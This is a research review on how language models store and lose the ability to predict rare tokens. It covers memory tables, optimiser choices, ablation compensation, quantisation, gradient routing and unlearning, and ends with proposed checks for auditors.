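These results show that a built-in component can take over work that shared neurons would otherwise learn to do in training. They don't show that an ordinary transformer already contains such a component. The MoE baseline scored 48.8 on TriviaQA without any tables. Engram-27B scored 50.7 with its tables, but would score about 15 if they were removed. An ordinary network can therefore learn to do most of this work, and Engram came to rely on its tables because they were present during training. Similarly, the built-in copying component in *Copy-Paste Language Models* took over work that induction heads do in ordinary models.

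Each phrase in a table also has a known address, whereas in an ordinary transformer an editor would first have to find out which weights to change. *EngramEdit* (2026) uses these addresses to update a model's knowledge. It stores a correction for each chosen phrase and adds it whenever the phrase appears, leaving the original tables unchanged.

It is unknown whether such a memory would also replace the plateau neurons. To test this, researchers could take two matched models, one with tables and one without, and rank each model's neurons by their influence on rare tokens. A weaker plateau in the model with tables would suggest that plateau neurons normally store the kind of information that the tables provide. If the neurons mainly regulate confidence, the plateau might hardly change.

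### Should a designer change the training or the architecture?

If training mainly determines how much capacity a model has for rare tokens, a designer can change the optimiser, the data or the loss and keep the architecture. If the architecture is the main limit, the designer needs a different vocabulary, other experts or a memory. The evidence for these options varies widely:

| Change | Best evidence for rare items | Main weakness |
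|---|---|---|
| Optimiser | Adam learned rare tokens that SGD hardly learned, and Muon beat Adam on rare facts | The facts concerned invented people |
| Weight decay | More decay raised the loss on rare tokens and hardly changed it on common ones | The tests included unusually strong decay |
| Loss weighting | SGD did better when rare classes counted for more | Language models normally use other optimisers |
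| Data mix | Models did arithmetic better with numbers that were common in training | Correlation only |
| Vocabulary | Enlarging it raised the loss on the 20,000 rarest words from 11.2 to 13.4 nats | One small model |
| Experts | Fixed routes for infrequent tokens slightly reduced the overall loss | No separate loss for rare tokens |
| Memory | TIDE had a lower loss in every frequency group | About three times as many parameters |

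Bayat Makou and colleagues cite the arithmetic result from Razeghi and colleagues (2022). The result suggests that adding examples of rare items would help, but common numbers may also be easier for other reasons.

The evidence is most direct for the optimiser, weight decay and vocabulary, because researchers changed each of them and measured the effect on rare items. It also makes sense to try changing the optimiser or weight decay first, since neither makes the finished model larger or slower. A memory is more attractive when storage is plentiful and computation is limited, but its benefit for rare words is largely untested in models of equal size.

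Longer training is another option, because *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* found that models learn many rare tokens late. Comparisons of longer training with a built-in memory or a new optimiser should measure the loss separately for each token frequency group, because the average loss can hide worse predictions of rare words.

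## What does the answer change for auditing a model?

An auditor may need to know whether a model can still handle rare words after a developer has compressed it, removed knowledge from it or retrained it. If the capacity for rare words is built into the architecture, it has the same documented location in every model with that design. If training produces it, it depends on the training run, so two models with the same design may need separate searches. What the auditor can do after finding the capacity depends on how it is organised.

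### Known modules and scattered neurons

If a model handled rare tokens in a known module, an auditor could record when the module was active, compare predictions with and without it, and remove it if necessary. Engram's memory tables come closest to such a module, since switching them off mainly affected the model's answers to factual questions. But an auditor can't tell what a module contains from its location alone. The least-used expert in an MoE model, for example, is probably not a rare-token module, since experts tend to specialise by token, script or subject.

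If the capacity is scattered, the auditor has to search each new model. Few neurons have close counterparts in versions of the model trained from other random seeds, so a list of important neurons from one training run is of little use for another. The list may still be useful when a developer adapts an existing model, because entropy neurons largely stay the same when a model is trained to be an assistant.

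The auditor also has to test groups of neurons, because some neurons can substitute for one another, like the six that handle the word after "an" in Llama-3.1-8B. Testing every group is infeasible, since a layer of 4,096 neurons contains 8.4 million pairs and 11.4 billion groups of three. The graph method of Shilov and colleagues narrows the search, but it scores neurons by their effect on the model's top prediction, which is seldom a rare token. An auditor would need to score them by their effect on the correct token instead.

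### When other parts compensate for the damage

Removing a component can have little effect because other components respond to its absence. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) studied this in a 7-billion-parameter model on 1,209 factual prompts. It measured how much each layer added directly to the logit of the model's top token, then replaced the layer's output with its output from another prompt and measured how far the logit fell.

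For most layers, ablation lowered the top token's logit by less than the layer's direct contribution. We would expect the fall to be at least that large, because later layers also lose some of their input. But a later attention layer often contributed more after the ablation, and late MLPs that normally reduce the top token's logit reduced it less. In the middle layers, these responses restored about 70% of the lost logit, so ablation would measure a contribution of 1 logit as only about 0.3.

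This effect can't hide the plateau neurons, because they are in the last MLP and only the final LayerNorm can respond to their removal, but an auditor who also searched earlier layers would have to allow for it. Neurons in the last MLP can also mask one another in a simpler way. Suppose the correct token leads its only rival by 8 logits, and two neurons each supply 3 of these. With a lead of $m$, the loss is $\ln(1+e^{-m})$. Removing one neuron cuts the lead to 5 and raises the loss by 0.006 nats. Removing both cuts it to 2 and raises the loss by 0.127 nats, about 20 times as much.

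Compensation can also depend on a model's size. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, examined attention heads that retrieve a name from earlier in a prompt. For example, after "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should prefer "Mary" to "John". They compared Pythia models after removing heads that directly contributed 0.5 logits to this preference. In Pythia-410M, the rest of the network more than compensated, leaving the preference about 0.05 logits stronger than before. In Pythia-12B, the preference fell by about 0.38 logits. An auditor who looked only at the smaller model's output would conclude that the heads did nothing.

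Part of the difference comes from heads that suppress the retrieved name. They normally subtract about 1.1 logits in Pythia-410M but only 0.2 in Pythia-12B. Removing the retrieving heads makes the suppressing heads subtract less, and the smaller model has more suppression to lose.

These figures don't provide a general correction for ablation results. The model that McGrath and colleagues studied made up for a much larger share of the damage than Pythia-12B did, but the two studies removed different components and used different tasks. Neither compared rare tokens with common ones.

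### How average loss hides damage to rare tokens

The change in a model's average loss is the sum of the changes in each frequency band, weighted by the band's share of the text:

$$\Delta\bar{\mathcal{L}}=\sum_b w_b\,\Delta\mathcal{L}_b .$$

If rare tokens make up 1% of the text and their loss rises by 1.0 nat while nothing else changes, the average rises by

$$0.01\times 1.0+0.99\times 0=0.01 .$$

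When loss on rare tokens rises by 1.0 nat, the model typically gives the correct rare token only 37% of its previous probability, but perplexity over all text rises by just 1%. Lowering the loss on other tokens by about 0.01 nats would cancel that 1% rise, so brief retraining after compression could restore overall perplexity without repairing rare-token predictions.

An auditor therefore has to report the loss separately for each frequency band, and needs enough text to measure each one. Suppose the change in loss varies from one rare token to the next with a standard deviation of 2 nats. Measuring the average change with a standard error of 0.05 nats would take 1,600 independent occurrences of rare tokens, or about 160,000 tokens of ordinary text. The sample of 25,088 tokens in the plateau studies would contain about 250 such occurrences, which gives a standard error of 0.13 nats.

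The bands should be narrow, because the most common tokens in a wide band will dominate its average. Under-trained tokens belong in a separate group, since the model couldn't use them properly even before the change.

### Does compression harm rare words more?

Quantisation compresses a model by storing its weights with fewer bits. Singh, Dadwhal and Vedak (2026), in *Saying, Not Knowing*, tested 27 quantised models with 0.35 to 14 billion parameters on 429 rare English words. They asked each model to define each word and use it in a sentence, and repeated this at several levels of compression, down to about 2.6 bits per weight.

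At that level, some models became unusable. In the other models with fewer than 2 billion parameters, the score for defining words fell by 20–67%, typically several times as much as the score for using them. Before compression, a Granite model with about 1 billion parameters correctly defined "dirge" as a mournful song. The compressed version described it as a possible misspelling but still produced sentences such as "We decided to take a dirge through Europe".

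The researchers also tested 100 common words. Definitions of rare words got worse than those of common words in all eight small models compared, and the difference was significant in six. Most models above about 3 billion parameters kept their definitions, and a widely used 4-bit format caused no clear damage in models with at least 1 billion parameters.

Perplexity was a poor guide to the damage. It rose by 44.7% in one model that lost only 3.6% of its definitions, and by 47.6% in another that lost 43.6%.

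Copying a rare word from the prompt takes less stored knowledge than using its meaning, as in the experiments of Bayat Makou and colleagues. Both tasks supply the rare word, so they don't test whether the model would predict it when the prompt doesn't contain it. They also use rare words, which aren't necessarily rare tokens.

These results can be consistent with Gupta and colleagues' finding that larger models repair less damage. Gupta and colleagues compared models after a similar amount of damage to one kind of attention head, while Singh and colleagues compressed whole models to similar precision. A larger model may suffer less damage from the same compression even if it repairs a smaller share of that damage.

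Difficulty could again explain part of the effect. Singh and colleagues cite a study of factual recall by Wang and colleagues (2026), in which quantisation did more harm where the original model was less accurate. Models probably define common words more reliably than rare ones, so a fair comparison would use common and rare words that the model defined equally accurately before compression.

For facts, compression doesn't always harm rare knowledge most. Singh and colleagues also cite Wu and colleagues (2026), who applied eleven compression methods to three models with 8 or 9 billion parameters. The models lost more of their original accuracy on questions about popular subjects than on questions about obscure ones. However, the study measured popularity by Wikipedia page views rather than word frequency, and Singh and colleagues found little damage to definitions in models of that size.

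Evidence on pruning is thinner. Hooker and colleagues reported in 2019 that compression disproportionately hurt performance on rare examples, but they studied image classifiers. *COMPACT* (2025) removes rare tokens from a language model's vocabulary on the grounds that they contribute little to performance on language tasks. An auditor who relied on the same tasks would be unlikely to notice what the model had lost.

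### Can training put knowledge in a known place?

A developer can also choose in advance where a model will store something, by controlling which weights each piece of training data may change. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, do this by masking gradients. In its simplest form, the update for a group of weights $\theta_g$ on a training example $z$ is

$$\theta_g \leftarrow \theta_g-\eta\,m_g(z)\,\nabla_{\theta_g}\mathcal{L}(z),$$

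where $\eta$ is the step size. The mask $m_g(z)$ is 1 if the example may change the group and 0 if it may not. For a text about biology, the mask could be 1 for a small reserved group and 0 for everything else. The whole model would still make the prediction, but only the reserved weights would learn from the error.

Cloud and colleagues masked the gradients flowing back through the network's activations instead of masking the weight updates directly. In one experiment, they routed predictions of the token "California" to a single coordinate of the residual stream. After training, the tokens most closely aligned with that coordinate included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", although they had not routed those tokens.

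Absorption occurs when a reserved region of the model learns something useful and the model uses that region for related data too. The model is then less likely to learn the same thing elsewhere, so a developer may not need to label every relevant example.

In a model with 0.7 billion parameters, Cloud and colleagues routed 20 tokens related to virology to 80 neurons in each of eight layers. Deleting those neurons raised the loss by 1.69 nats on text related to biological weapons and by 1.94 on ordinary web text, so the model also used them for ordinary text. After brief further training on ordinary text and two of the biological texts, the loss was still 0.182 nats above its original level on the biological texts, but only 0.032 above it on ordinary text.

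In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) masked the weight updates directly. They trained a 254-million-parameter model on Wikipedia and reserved 1 of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 neurons in each block for biology. On text known not to be about biology, they switched the reserved parts off so that the rest of the model would learn to work without them.

With the reserved parts deleted, the model needed 92 million tokens of biology text to relearn the subject as well as an ordinary model knew it. A model treated with RMU, a method that removes knowledge from a finished model, needed 13 million. Leaving biology and related subjects out of the training data made biology as hard to relearn as deleting the reserved parts did, but the model then knew less about the related subjects. Masking slowed training on general knowledge by about 5%.

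*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to models with up to 5 billion parameters. It added small modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Removing a module had much the same effect as leaving its subject out of the training data.

The modules had a clear advantage when the researchers labelled only half of the training data. After the researchers removed the modules, the model's loss on the removed subjects matched that of an ordinary model after 60% of its training. When they filtered out the labelled texts instead, the loss matched that of an ordinary model after 85% of its training. They tested this with an 800-million-parameter model, and trained the largest models only once per setting.

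Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, have since used gradient routing to fine-tune models with 8 and 32 billion parameters. They added new neurons to trained models and used them to isolate behaviour learned during fine-tuning. This doesn't help an auditor find knowledge that an ordinary model already has.

With gradient routing, the designer chooses where the reserved capacity is, and training determines what it learns. None of these studies routed data by token frequency. Frequency would be easier to label than biology text, and a developer might keep the weights in a rare-token region at higher precision when compressing the model. But absorption could cause the region to learn about common words too, and the rest of the model might still learn much about the rare ones.

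### What does unlearning do to rare tokens?

Nobody appears to have published how the damage from unlearning varies with token frequency. The closest evidence comes from studies that measured the loss on individual tokens. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, removing biology knowledge raised the loss on many biology tokens, not just on a few extreme cases. Roland and colleagues examined short sample sentences and found the increase concentrated on a few technical terms.

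Technical terms are often rare, so a higher loss on rare tokens may be what the developer intended. To find unintended damage, an auditor would need to compare the loss on rare tokens from unrelated subjects before and after the removal.

### Does finding knowledge show where to change it?

Locating a fact in a model may not show where to edit it. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) tested this with causal tracing, which corrupts a model's input and then restores individual internal vectors to see which ones bring back the right answer. The tracing results did not help identify the best MLP layer to edit when replacing a fact. For one of the other kinds of edit tested, the tracing results were related to success, but the choice of layer predicted success far better.

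Editing a layer can change a model's answer even if that layer never stored the fact, because every layer adds to the same residual stream. Suppose layer 5 puts the correct answer 3 logits ahead of the next candidate and layer 8 contributes nothing. An edit that makes layer 8 subtract 4 logits from the correct answer will change the prediction.

*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025) takes up the reverse question of whether a successful edit shows where a fact is stored. The same example suggests caution, because a successful edit in layer 8 would not show that the fact had been stored there. An auditor who finds neurons that matter for rare tokens should therefore test any proposed edit separately.

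Knowing where a capability is located in a model can still help a developer preserve it. Gupta and colleagues cite Task-Circuit Quantization (Xiao and colleagues, 2025), which keeps the weights that matter for a task at higher precision and compresses the rest.

### Checks for an audit

The evidence suggests eight checks for an audit of rare-token capacity:

| Check | Error it guards against | Largest relevant test so far |
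|---|---|---|
| Measure the loss by frequency band | A stable average hides damage to rare tokens | Definitions of rare words, up to 14B parameters |
| Compare rare tokens with common ones that had the same loss | Difficulty looks like rarity | None published for the plateau |
| Remove groups of neurons | Neurons mask one another | Llama-3.1-8B, not sorted by frequency |
| Try each circuit on other frequency bands | Differences in structure look like differences in function | Pythia, up to 1.4B |
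| Repeat each circuit extraction | One run's arbitrary choices look like a mechanism | Pythia, up to 1.4B |
| Run the method on a model with known specialisation | An insensitive method finds nothing | Small purpose-built transformers |
| Compare training checkpoints | A built-in difference looks like a learned one | Small Pythia models for the plateau |
| Retrain after removing knowledge | Hidden knowledge looks deleted | Up to 5B, by subject |

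The transfer tests and repeated extractions matter most when an auditor wants to claim that rare tokens have their own circuit. Without these checks, Bayat Makou and colleagues could have mistaken phantom specialisation for real specialisation. They suggest extracting a circuit several times and keeping only the connections that appear in most runs. Nobody has shown that this works for rare tokens in models as large as those companies now deploy.

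Some checks also depend on the developer's cooperation. Ablation and circuit extraction require the model's weights, and studying how the specialisation arose requires training checkpoints, which few developers release. Exact frequency bands require counts from the training text, although a large public corpus could provide a rough substitute. An outsider can measure the loss in each band without the weights if the service reveals the probabilities of the correct tokens. If it returns only text, the auditor can still ask the model to define rare and common words before and after an update.
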